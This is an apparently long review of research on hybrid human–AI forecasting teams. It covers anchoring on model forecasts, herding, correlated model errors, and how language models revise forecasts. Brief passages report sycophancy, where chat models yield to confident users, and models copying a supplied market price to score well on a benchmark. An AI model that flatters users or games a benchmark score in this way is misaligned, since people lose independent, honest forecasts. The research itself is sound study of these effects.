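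*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a small pilot with both baselines that the 2023 experiment lacked. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, put them in teams of three and gave each team ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Some teams had one of four models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro. Each person entered their own forecast, and the models also answered all 30 questions in the pool by themselves. Ming sorted the people with models into three groups by how they had worked.

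| Forecaster | Number | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | 4 | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with a model averaged a score of about 13.6, where lower is better. That is slightly better than people without a model but more than twice the score of the models alone, so the average matches the meta-analysis. People who used the model to check a guess scored worse than 25, which is what they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

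The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model had a lower score than any of the four models alone, the best of which scored 4.6. This is the closest result to complementarity in these forecasting experiments, but the group is very small. Ming classified the participants afterwards, so the label may partly pick out people who would have done well anyway. They also answered only ten questions each, while the models answered thirty, so an easier set of questions could explain a gap this small. Copying the market price would have given a score of about 3.5, and Ming says the planned follow-up must control the timing of forecasts relative to the market.

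Ming's notes on how these nine people worked fit the finding about dividing the task. The people looked for events that could upset the forecast, while the model handled the parts that depended on data. The nine also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. Reasoning ability predicted accuracy among people without a model, but not among all those with one.

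The pilot also included a rough version of the group missing from the 2023 experiment, another 30 people who used a small model that Ming had retuned to ask questions and withhold answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the model's answers scored 14.9, about the same as people with no model. For them, at least, the benefit of a model seems to have come from its forecasts rather than the conversation. The few who reasoned back and forth with the model scored 4.2 even without its answers, which suggests that they may not have needed a model's forecasts.

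## Anchoring, discounting and herding around a model's forecast

A forecaster who sees a model's number can adjust toward it too little or too much, and the adjustment that is best for that person can be bad for the group. People mostly adjust too little when an algorithm gives only a number, but when a language model's answer comes with an argument, they often accept it whether or not it is right. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who consulted a machine alone, so it shows what the human members bring to a hybrid team's discussion but not what happens once the discussion starts.

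### What SAGE users did with the model's number

Because SAGE recorded no first estimates, Abeliuk and colleagues compared two random groups of unpaid volunteers in a season before the 2019 trial. Only one group saw the ARIMA model's forecast, and the other group's forecasts were used to estimate what the first would have predicted without it. Suppose the model forecasts 60 percent on some question, the group that didn't see the forecast averages 20 percent, and the group that did averages 25.6 percent. Seeing the forecast moved the average 5.6 of the 40 points toward the model, so the group's weight on its own view, α, is 0.86, the tournament's average.

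The same α predicts how much the forecasts bunch together. The gap between any two people's forecasts shrinks to α times its old size, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is multiplied by α². The variance was 0.073 without the model and 0.052 with it. The paper's labels give the higher figure to the group that saw the model, but its equation requires the reverse, and the square root of 0.052 ÷ 0.073 is 0.84, close to 0.86. The variance was therefore more than a quarter lower with the model, although people gave it a weight of only 14 percent.

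Better forecasters used the model more. Abeliuk and colleagues sorted people by their accuracy on 126 other questions, which had no model forecast. In the regression on the weights people gave their own view, the baseline was 0.85 for the better half and 0.93 for the weaker half. The better half also gave the model more weight on questions where it was more accurate than most people. The weaker half did this only slightly, and that result could be due to chance. The regression explains less than a fifth of the variation in the weights.

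Giving the model's forecast a weight of 14 percent was not obviously a mistake at the time. The researchers' simulations suggested that it was sensible for people to weight their own view heavily unless they had strong reason to expect the model to be more accurate.

### Confirmation bias or anchoring

Two biases could explain these weights. Anchoring would keep people too close to the model's forecast, while confirmation bias would lead them to accept it mainly when it supported what they already thought. Abeliuk and colleagues favor confirmation bias as the explanation. They count a model as confirming when its forecast is more extreme than the group's in the direction the group already leans. If the group is at 30 percent, for example, a model at 10 percent is confirming but one at 60 percent is not. Forecasters gave confirming models about 6 points more weight, and the effect was nearly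 twice as large among the weaker forecasters.

Their case against anchoring is less convincing. They reasoned that anchoring fades when people are uncertain, so it should have given the model less influence on questions where forecasts varied widely. The model had slightly more influence on those questions, by an amount barely distinguishable from zero. But it seems just as natural to expect someone with no idea of the answer to rely heavily on the only number on the screen.

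The formula can't distinguish discounting from anchoring either. A person who starts at 10 percent and moves 14 percent of the way toward the model's 60 ends at 17, as does a person who starts at 60 and moves 86 percent of the way back toward 10. Only a record of the person's first estimate could show which happened. The paper's example, a question about the South Korean won in June 2018, looks a lot like anchoring. The two groups began with similar forecasts, and then the group without the model moved toward the right answer while the other stayed near the model's forecast.

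Giving extra weight to a model that confirms the forecaster's view is not necessarily a bias. If a forecaster at 30 percent and a model at 10 percent have separate evidence against an event that started at even odds, the two together justify about 5 percent. A forecaster who moved to 10 percent would be too cautious, but the move would count as complete trust in the model because the formula allows only averages of the two forecasts.

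A later experiment seems to contradict the SAGE result. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people judge from photographs how likely someone was to be over 21, then showed them whether an AI considered the person more likely to be over or under 21. Across 60,252 judgments, confident people hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them and changed them most when it disagreed. After an "over 21" verdict, the estimates of people who already put the chance above about 62 percent did not change on average.

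The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the SAGE study measured the share of the gap to the model's forecast that people closed, while this one measured how far they moved. Someone at 95 percent can move up only 5 points, so an AI that agrees with them can get a lot of weight but change their forecast very little. The verdicts also came without a probability, so a confident person who agreed with one had no number to move toward. In both studies, people reacted more to a machine that was further from their own view, since the model's weight in SAGE also rose with the gap.

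### More weight than human advice, but still too little

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than on identical advice labelled as coming from other people. When participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved 45 percent of the way toward an estimate they thought came from an algorithm, and 30 percent of the way toward the same estimate from other people. When they forecast songs' positions in the charts, the figures were 37 and 21 percent. Psychologists had long assumed that people distrust algorithms, and when the researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of a similar experiment, on average they expected the opposite preference.

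People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still use it too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm's estimate was the average of 314 people's estimates, so a typical participant should have dropped their own guess almost entirely. Participants moved 34 percent of the way toward it. When the advice came from a single other person, they moved about a quarter of the way, though the best move was about 50 percent. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell further short of the weight they should have given it.

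Professionals discounted advice the most. Logg and colleagues gave three forecasting questions and one estimation task to 70 people working in US national security and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The study had only three forecasting questions, and the advice on one was badly wrong (12 percent for an event that happened), so it is hard to estimate how much accuracy the professionals lost by discounting advice.

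In the forecasting game of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 students saw numbers that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to an AI or an expert. The September 2026 version of the paper uses all the revisions to fit one weight for each source of advice. The fitted weights are 0.55 for a personal AI, 0.55 for a human expert and 0.65 for a city government's own AI system, with intervals wide enough that the three may not differ. They are higher than the 0.41 and 0.44 based on individual ratios, possibly because the fit counts large gaps between forecast and advice more heavily. When the students saw both AI recommendations at once, they kept only about a third of the weight on their own forecast, which is reasonable if the two AIs make different mistakes but much less so if their mistakes are the same.

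### When the adviser argues its case

There is little sign so far that the reasons a language model gives for its forecast help people judge whether to believe it. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from a GPT model. Neither the correctness of the advice nor the presence of a written justification significantly changed how much weight the students gave it.

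Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, let people discuss reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. That answer was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to accept the reliable model's answers 67 percent of the time and the unreliable model's 21 percent. Without that feedback, they accepted the reliable model's answers 38 percent of the time and the unreliable model's 48 percent, so they did not trust the reliable model more.

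Even with feedback, people learned slowly. In the first experiment, 61 percent of people whose model had just been wrong four times in a row still accepted its fifth answer. Across all participants, confidence on that last question rose from 21 to 76 percent during the conversation, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent. In another experiment, people accepted language models' answers 83 percent of the time and human advisers' answers 65 percent of the time.

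These questions had fixed answers, and an ordinary assistant is not designed to mislead. The finding about feedback is still worrying for forecasters, who often wait months for a question to resolve and may consult a model on dozens of others in the meantime. Trust can also grow without evidence of accuracy. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more confidence in the AI during the task than people who worked alone.

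Trust measured by questionnaire is a poor predictor of influence, though. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. Yet the donation decisions of people advised by a model did not differ from those of people advised by a human or by no one.

### How advice can help every person and hurt the group

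Suppose ten people make independent errors with a variance of 0.04 (a typical error of 20 points), and a model makes errors with a variance of 0.02 (about 14 points), independent of theirs. Each person moves a share w of the way toward the model. A person's final error is then (1 − w) times their own error plus w times the model's, and its variance is:

Person's variance = (1 − w)² × 0.04 + w² × 0.02

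Each person's variance is smallest, at 0.013, when they give the model's forecast a weight of w = 2/3. This is two thirds lower than if they ignored the model, so everyone has good reason to follow it that far.

The group's average behaves differently. Averaging ten independent errors divides their variance by ten, to 0.004. The model's error is the same in all ten forecasts, so averaging doesn't reduce it:

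Group's variance = (1 − w)² × 0.004 + w² × 0.02

At w = 2/3 this is 0.0093, more than double its value before anyone saw the model, so the group has become less accurate even though every member has become more accurate.

The result depends on people's errors being independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the group's average starts at 0.04 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.0148, because part of each error is shared and doesn't cancel. The same copying now lowers the variance to 0.0105.

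| Share of the way each person moves | Each person's variance | Group's variance, independent human errors | Group's variance, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0040 | 0.0148 |
| 14% | 0.0300 | 0.0034 | 0.0113 |
| One third | 0.0200 | 0.0040 | 0.0088 |
| Two thirds | 0.0133 | 0.0093 | 0.0105 |
| All the way | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

When people move a fraction w of the way toward the model's forecast, the group gains as long as w is below 2G ÷ (G + M), where G is the variance of the group's average before anyone sees the model and M is the model's variance. This limit is one third if people's errors are independent and 85 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Moving two thirds of the way helps the group once that correlation exceeds about 0.17.

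The second row uses the weight from SAGE. A move of 14 percent is far too small for any one of these ten people, but it is close to the best for the group if their errors are independent. So discounting advice, which psychologists treat as an error, can help the group, even unintentionally.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, measured both sides of this trade-off between individual accuracy and independent errors. People in the control group, who had no AI, were right on 77.8 percent of cases individually and 82.1 percent as committees. The committees would have reached 87.4 percent if their members' errors had been independent. People who had AI help on the first 15 cases and then worked unaided were right on 87.7 percent individually and 93.2 percent as committees, compared with 95.8 percent if errors had been independent. Shared errors therefore lowered their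 committees' accuracy by less than in the control group. A third group, which had less AI help and only during training, lost slightly more accuracy to shared errors than the control group did, but its committees were still more accurate, at 86.1 percent. None of these people could see the AI during the scored cases, so the results reflect what they had learned from it. Errors should be more alike when people can copy a live forecast.

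### How later discussion can count the model again

A group whose members consult a model before discussing their forecasts can easily give the model more weight than anyone intends. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each moved halfway toward the model's forecast of 60 percent on Chinese youth unemployment, so that their mean is 37.5 percent. The team then averages their three forecasts with the model's, giving each a quarter of the weight, and gets 43 percent. The model's actual weight is 62.5 percent, because each person's forecast already gives the model's half the weight.

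If the three people now see that 43 percent and move halfway toward it without learning anything new about unemployment, their own average rises from 37.5 to about 40 percent, and the model's share of it rises from 50 to 56 percent.

A group that treats agreement as evidence can give a model's forecast too much weight, because three people who took their forecasts from the same model provide only one independent opinion. The slides for *AI in Information Cascades*, a theoretical study of analysts who make recommendations one after another, use the term "echo-herding" for a run of identical choices produced this way. Rational analysts who arrive later would see that the run might repeat a single signal and would discount it. But to discount it by the right amount, they need to know who consulted the AI, and people in a discussion may not say whether they did.

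SAGE risked the same double counting because its final formula combined the machine's forecast with those of people who had often seen it. A team can avoid this error by averaging the estimates that members recorded before they consulted a model. It can also give members different evidence to read. Xu and colleagues report in their survey of language-model forecasters that giving forecasters different evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantive revisions than giving them the same evidence.

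### "The Oracle's Fingerprint"

Consulting several models would solve much of the problem if the models made different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* examines whether they do, and whether their mistakes have already spread to human forecasters.

In the first of its three studies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed it (0.78). All three tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. By the usual formula, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (the paper reports about 1.3).

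The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because even unrelated forecasters tend to err in the same direction on yes-or-no questions. The AIA Forecaster and the prediction market had an implied correlation of about 0.81 on a slightly different measure, even though they are separate sources. The paper contrasts its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but it takes that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same 568 questions.

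The models were also old, had no search tool, and were told to give a number without reasoning. Current systems can search for different evidence, which should make their errors less alike, though it is unclear by how much. The choice of the second model also matters, as Aitchison and colleagues found with teams of newer models.

The second study looked for the models' influence on human forecasts. It used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast just before that month with its forecast three months later. The crowd did move in the models' direction (a correlation of 0.20). But news arriving over those months could have pushed the crowd toward the truth, and the models' forecasts also leaned that way, so a regression separated the two:

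Crowd's shift = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, with a 95 percent interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the crowd was at 30 percent and the models at 50, the models would have moved the crowd's forecast toward their own by about half a percentage point. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so its result doesn't rule one out.

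The top of the interval is about 7 percent, while SAGE users moved 14 percent of the way toward their model, so the Metaculus crowd apparently followed language models less closely than SAGE's users followed ARIMA. But the language models' forecasts came from models released well after the period in question, and anyone who consulted ChatGPT that winter may have received quite different numbers. Metaculus also uses a median, which might not move if only a minority of forecasters copied a model.

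The third study compared the crowd's biases with the models' across five subjects, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models overestimated most on largely the same subjects (a correlation of 0.87). Afterward the correlation was −0.28. The paper concludes that models learned their biases from people and did not introduce new ones.

Models could plausibly inherit human biases, since they learn from human writing, but this is weak evidence that they do. Each correlation is based on five points, one of which comes from only six questions in the later period, and the change between periods could easily be chance, according to a test. The paper lists a single model bias for each subject, and 199 of the 259 questions came from the earlier period. If few of the technology events in those questions happened, for example, both the crowd and the models would appear to have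 overestimated their likelihood, and the biases would match even if the models had inherited nothing.

### When moving toward the model is justified

The comparison that matters for the group is between the model and the group's average forecast, although people deciding whether to follow a model naturally compare it with themselves. If the model is at least as accurate as the group's average on a set of questions, moving every member the same fraction of the way toward it can't worsen the group's Brier score on those questions, however far they move and however correlated the errors are. The group may still gain less than it would from a well-weighted average. If the model is less accurate than the group's average, a small move may improve the score but a large one will worsen it.

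By this test, members of the public lose no accuracy by following a good AI forecasting system, which beats even the median of a public survey. By contrast, the Metaculus crowd in "The Oracle's Fingerprint" had a Brier score of 0.084, while the best of the three models had 0.161. Any move toward that model would have made the crowd's forecasts worse unless the correlation between the crowd's errors and the model's was below about 0.72. Today's professionals are close to the dividing line, because the best team of bots roughly ties with their median. A single general-purpose chatbot is weaker than that team, so professionals who all rely heavily on the same chatbot could still lower their group's accuracy.

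*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for yes-or-no judgments. It compares a person who takes an AI's advice with a setup where the person and the AI judge independently and a tiebreaker settles disagreements. When the AI is more accurate, a person who accepts most of its advice can beat the independent setup, even if they can barely tell good advice from bad. When the person is more accurate, taking advice beats the independent setup only under much narrower conditions.

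Evidence from financial markets suggests that herding around language models occurs outside the laboratory. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares small investors' trading during 21 ChatGPT outages with the same hours on earlier days. During outages, indirect measures of disagreement among investors rose, and stocks moved together less. In a typical industry, the main common movement explained 14 percent of price variation during outages and 21 percent otherwise. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall further within minutes of a wave of selling and recover within days, which points to overreaction more than to learning. Many of those price estimates are only weakly significant, and the data do not show which investors used ChatGPT or what it told them.

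Results for professional analysts are mixed. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT reduced analysts' forecast accuracy, so at least some of their reliance on it had been justified. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that after the data company FactSet added generative AI to its product in 2023, analysts' reports drew on 26 percent more distinct sources, but their relative accuracy fell when they had a lot of information to process. Neither result shows how much analysts relied on the AI's conclusions and how much on the material it gathered, and only reliance on the conclusions creates the shared error in the ten-person example.

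## How language models revise forecasts when shown other views

In a hybrid team, people also influence the model. To add to what they know, the model has to use their good arguments without accepting every argument they make. Experiments show that language models often forecast better after seeing someone else's forecast, but the gains from discussion are small. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that a plain average of human and model forecasts was more accurate than the models' revised forecasts. In all of this work, the models either exchanged views with other models or received outside information, and no person replied to them.

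### One round of reading each other's reasons

Schneider and Schramm tested model-only groups in four arrangements, which varied both the models in the group and the information each model received. A group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. To give the models information to exchange, the researchers had a language model condense the Metaculus comments on each question into three separate packets. For a question about whether new US jobless claims would exceed 220,000 in a week of June 2025, the packets covered recent claims figures, layoffs and hiring, and the states where claims had changed most. Each model got all three packets in the "shared" arrangements and one packet in the "distributed" arrangements.

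In the second round, each model received a prompt to check the others' forecasts and reasons for evidence it had not considered, with an instruction not to feel obliged to change its own forecast. The table shows the accuracy of the group's median forecast before and after this exchange.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
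| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Different models | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 | −0.008 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 | +0.007 |
| Copies of one model | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 | +0.001 |

Groups of different models gained about 4 percent both when they shared the same information and when they had different packets. Only the gain with shared information is statistically significant, because the changes varied much more from question to question when the packets differed. With different packets, the 202 questions were enough to reliably detect only changes of about 0.047 or more, over twice the observed change.

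The significant result isn't very secure either. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the simplest correction, multiplying by four, would raise the p-value from 0.017 to 0.068. But using the Brier score gives almost the same p-value (0.014), so the result does not depend on a few extreme forecasts.

Among the copies with shared information, nearly all of the worsening came from Gemini, whose log loss rose by 0.052 while the other two models hardly changed. Schneider and Schramm suspect that copies make the same errors, so a copy's forecast gives no independent view. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) supports this. In its artificial markets, 1,000 agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and mixing different models made the agents much less alike.

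### Why the gain has no known cause

The two information arrangements were meant to test whether discussion helps by pooling facts. If it does, discussion should help more when each model has facts that the others lack. The gains were almost equal in the two arrangements, which looks like evidence against pooling.

But the packets had no clear effect on accuracy. In the first round, before any discussion, models in the mixed groups had a log loss 0.038 lower with all three packets than with none (standard error 0.039). For the copies, the difference was 0.008. If the facts were useless, passing them on could not have improved the forecasts, and we would expect equal gains whether or not models are good at pooling useful facts.

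The packets may also have helped more than they appeared to. The 95 percent interval for the mixed groups ranges from an improvement of about 0.11, several times the gain from discussion, to a worsening of about 0.04.

In the shared arrangement, all the models had the same packets, so differences in packets cannot explain the gain of 0.020 (if it is real). The models may have recalled different facts from their training or found mistakes in one another's reasoning. Or the weaker models may have moved toward the stronger ones, which requires no understanding of the arguments. A formula that weighted each model's forecast by its past record could have the same effect without any discussion.

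### Giving each model different evidence

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, varied the evidence and the content of the discussion separately. They tested InfoDelphi, a system that runs three copies of GPT-5.4 mini, on 250 Polymarket questions that resolved in late 2025, each with up to 20 documents collected in advance. All three copies receive the most relevant half of the documents, and the system divides the rest among them. The copies then exchange reasons and the documents those reasons cite, but not probabilities. Each copy makes a second forecast, and the system averages these second forecasts.

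| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Split evidence, reasons exchanged | 0.1647 |
| Split evidence, only numbers exchanged | 0.1687 |
| Split evidence, no discussion | 0.1698 |
| Same evidence, reasons exchanged | 0.1649 |
| Same evidence, reasons and numbers exchanged | 0.1815 |
| The same 23.2% forecast on every question | 0.1782 |

(The full system also moves its averages toward 30 percent, which lowers the best score to 0.1575. The table leaves this step out because Li and colleagues chose its settings on the same 250 questions.)

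With split evidence, discussion improved the score by only 3 percent, from 0.1698 to 0.1647, and the difference was not statistically significant. Copies that had the same evidence and saw one another's numerical forecasts scored worst. Their score was significantly worse than that of the full arrangement, and slightly worse than the score from forecasting 23.2 percent, the share of events that happened, for every event.

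One round of discussion removed about three quarters of the disagreement among these copies and made their errors almost perfectly correlated. On one question, all three copies followed the same misleading document and scored 0.46. When the evidence was split among them, one copy kept a different view and the others corrected their forecasts in response to its argument, so the score improved to 0.07.

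Li and colleagues derive how splitting evidence should reduce error correlation. If a share s of the evidence is common to everyone, and the common and private parts are equally noisy, then:

Error correlation = s² ÷ (s² + (1 − s)²)

The correlation is 1 when everyone has the same evidence and 0.5 when half of it is shared. The formula assumes that errors from private evidence are independent. Copies of one model tend to misread different documents in similar ways, so the real reduction was smaller than the formula predicts.

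Li and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to splitting the evidence among the copies, but on the Polymarket questions, hiding the copies' numerical forecasts from each other was enough. Copies that all had the same evidence and exchanged only reasons scored 0.1649, practically the same as the full arrangement. On 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX, splitting the evidence as well as hiding the forecasts improved the score from 0.2426 to 0.2212, a significant difference. Both measures seem to protect against herding, and how much each one matters depends on the questions.

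Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups improved even though their members saw the same packets and one another's numbers, the combination that did worst in InfoDelphi. Different models may disagree enough to make up for sharing the same evidence, while copies of one model need different evidence or hidden numbers. This is consistent with a proof by Choi, Zhu and Li, which Li and colleagues cite. It shows that, under a simple model of belief, debate among copies with identical information does not change their expected accuracy from one round to the next.

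### Models that saw the human median

An older study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), tested how models revise their forecasts when shown people's forecasts. It first compared twelve models with the 925 people in a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. On 31 yes-or-no questions, the models' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20 and the people's had 0.19 (p = 0.85).

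The study was weaker evidence than it first seemed that a crowd of models could match a crowd of people. It could only rule out a difference larger than about 0.08, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored just 0.05 worse than the models. Tetlock, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the people were educated and reasonably numerate but not elite forecasters. Douven, whose own crowd of models did much worse than a live prediction market, says that the two studies address different questions. Traders in a market keep reacting to news and to one another, whereas the tournament median was closer to a set of separate judgments. Wilson reports that professional forecasters still had a clear lead over teams of bots in the second quarter of 2025.

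The second experiment is closer to a hybrid team. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, were given the median human forecast for the question, and revised. The prompt included a note that individuals rarely beat the crowd but that the crowd is sometimes wrong. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The models gave their forecasts as ranges, which narrowed when the human median fell inside them.

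The models also moved further when they had started further from the human median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the gap and the move. These correlations do not show that the moves were the right size, because a model that always closed a tenth of the gap would have a perfect correlation but make little use of what the people knew.

Averaging a model's first forecast equally with the human median moves the forecast halfway to that median on every question. Schoenegger and colleagues report that this simple averaging was more accurate than letting the models decide how far to revise each forecast. The models had little basis for deciding, because they saw the median without reasons and could not search the internet. The result is a reason to keep the no-discussion average as a baseline, but it does not prove that current models would do worse than that average, because GPT-4 and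 Claude 2 are three years old.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench, whose prompts can include the market price, provides a much larger test of how models respond to an outside forecast. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. Staying this close to the market price put it ahead of newer models on market questions.

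The exact matches are better evidence of copying than the correlation, because about half of the benchmark's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0 or 100 percent, and any two competent forecasters will be close together on those. Good Judgment used the correlation to question the claim that AI had caught up with superforecasters. But the correlation is for GPT-4.5, not the Cassi system behind that claim, and a forecast that resembles a price may still have been made independently.

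*The copier line* tested whether forecasters beat the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median beat the market in uncorrected tests (p = 0.004 and 0.017). These two results deserve some weight because both forecasters were already central to the dispute before the analysis.

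The comparison is also harder than the article's wording suggests, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the prompts contained a price from ten days earlier. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore count as worse than the market, so losing this comparison does not prove that a forecaster's changes to the supplied price made it less accurate. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above the estimate for copying the older price, although that count involves no significance test.

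ForecastBench's basic models give a cleaner comparison because they answered the same questions with and without the price. On an index where always forecasting 50 percent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, their typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Seeing the price helped the models a great deal, but they lost some of that gain by adjusting it, much as Tetlock did with his algorithm.

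An AI system also relied on markets in a Financial Times test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, according to Good Judgment, whose superforecasters were compared with the system. The newspaper tested the system on past meetings from November 2024 onward, with controls to keep later information out. The system was about as accurate as the market. In its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and for September 2025 it named the CME FedWatch Tool and Polymarket as starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

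A forecaster with no information beyond the market's should arguably follow the market. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that copying the market price works because prediction markets are very accurate, but they call it suboptimal because a model could look up the current price instead of copying one that is ten days old. People use prices too. The superforecasters saw them on ForecastBench, and one wrote that the market's 36 percent seemed about right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* attributes the difference between people and models to incentives, since people on these platforms are trying to beat the crowd, while a model can get a good benchmark score by matching it. The paper recommends measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast.

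Forecasters can improve on market forecasts for at least some questions. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes the Financial Times as finding that superforecasters beat the market on Federal Reserve decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were still doing so in 2025.

Copying the market price can be sensible for a model, but the copy adds nothing for a team that already knows the price. GPT-4.5's forecast typically differs from the price by 0.005, so the gain from averaging the two is only 0.005² ÷ 4, or about six millionths of a Brier point. A team should therefore ask for the model's forecast before showing it a market price or the members' forecasts, as Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji's results also suggest.

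### Responding to news and to confident people

Models that stay close to a price in the prompt can still respond too little to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave models news published after their training and compared the change in the models' forecasts with the change in human forecasts on Metaculus. The models often moved in the right direction, but much less than the people did. The change in human forecasts is an imperfect standard because the crowd may have overreacted or seen other news.

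Bayes' theorem gives the correct size of a change when the strength of the evidence is known:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25, and reads news with a likelihood ratio of 3. Its odds should rise to 0.75, which is a probability of 43 percent. A model that makes only half the correct change in log-odds ends at 30 percent.

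*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families and found that larger, more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. The study measured the correlation between expected and actual changes, so a model that always made half the correct change would score perfectly. More capable models may therefore be better at telling strong evidence from weak while still updating too little, which would fit the finding of Yuan and colleagues.

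Discussion creates the opposite risk, that a model will count the same evidence more than once. Multiplying the likelihoods of related observations overcounts the evidence, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which compares explicit use of Bayes' theorem with updates in words. If a news report justifies raising a forecast from 20 to 43 percent, the forecast should stay at 43 percent even when Ana, Ben and Carla all describe that report to the model. Treating their messages as three independent reports would raise it to 87 percent.

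Even less is known about how models respond to a person who sounds sure. Chat models tend to agree with their users (researchers call this sycophancy), so a confident forecaster might change a model's forecast without giving a good argument. No forecasting experiment appears to have tested this by varying the person's confidence while keeping the argument the same. The experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 2 can't answer the question because the models were given an anonymous median of human forecasts and advised to take it seriously.

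The closest work is *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which gives models the same information either as something they have learned or as something that "someone said", and compares how much their probabilities change. A literature search for the paper found no earlier comparison of these two wordings. The study tests the effect of attributing a claim to a speaker, but not the effect of the speaker's confidence.

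If models do yield to confidence, the most confident person in a hybrid team will influence the team's forecast twice, through their own forecast and through the model's. For example, on a question about Chinese youth unemployment, Ana, Ben and Carla might start with probabilities of 5, 10 and 30 percent and the model with 60, for a mean of 26.25 percent. If Ana insists that the rate always falls in August and the model drops to 20 percent, the mean falls to 16.25 percent, close to the 15 percent that the people would have reached without a model.

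## Groups in which people and language models discuss a forecast

No published experiment appears to have had people and language models all forecast, discuss and revise, and then compared the results with people alone, models alone and the average of their forecasts without discussion. In the closest study, from November 2026, an AI that supplied facts helped small groups pick the winners of baseball games, but the result is based on about 17 games. In the few others that come close, the model carried messages between human groups, answered questions, ran the meeting or argued against a prediction, and several of these studies did not involve future events.

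### An AI that supplies facts

In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) put baseball fans into chat rooms of four or five and gave them four and a half minutes to predict each game. In a random half of the rooms, a language-model agent called Scout joined the chat. It followed the conversation, searched the internet for facts the group seemed to lack, and posted them with their sources, whether or not anyone had asked. Its designers did not want it to give opinions about who would win. Scout wrote 18 percent of the messages in its rooms, and people posted at the same rate with or without it.

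The rooms swapped conditions after every question, so the same people forecast both with and without Scout. People in several rooms also predicted each game. This let the researchers separate Scout's effect from the effects of an easy game or a knowledgeable group.

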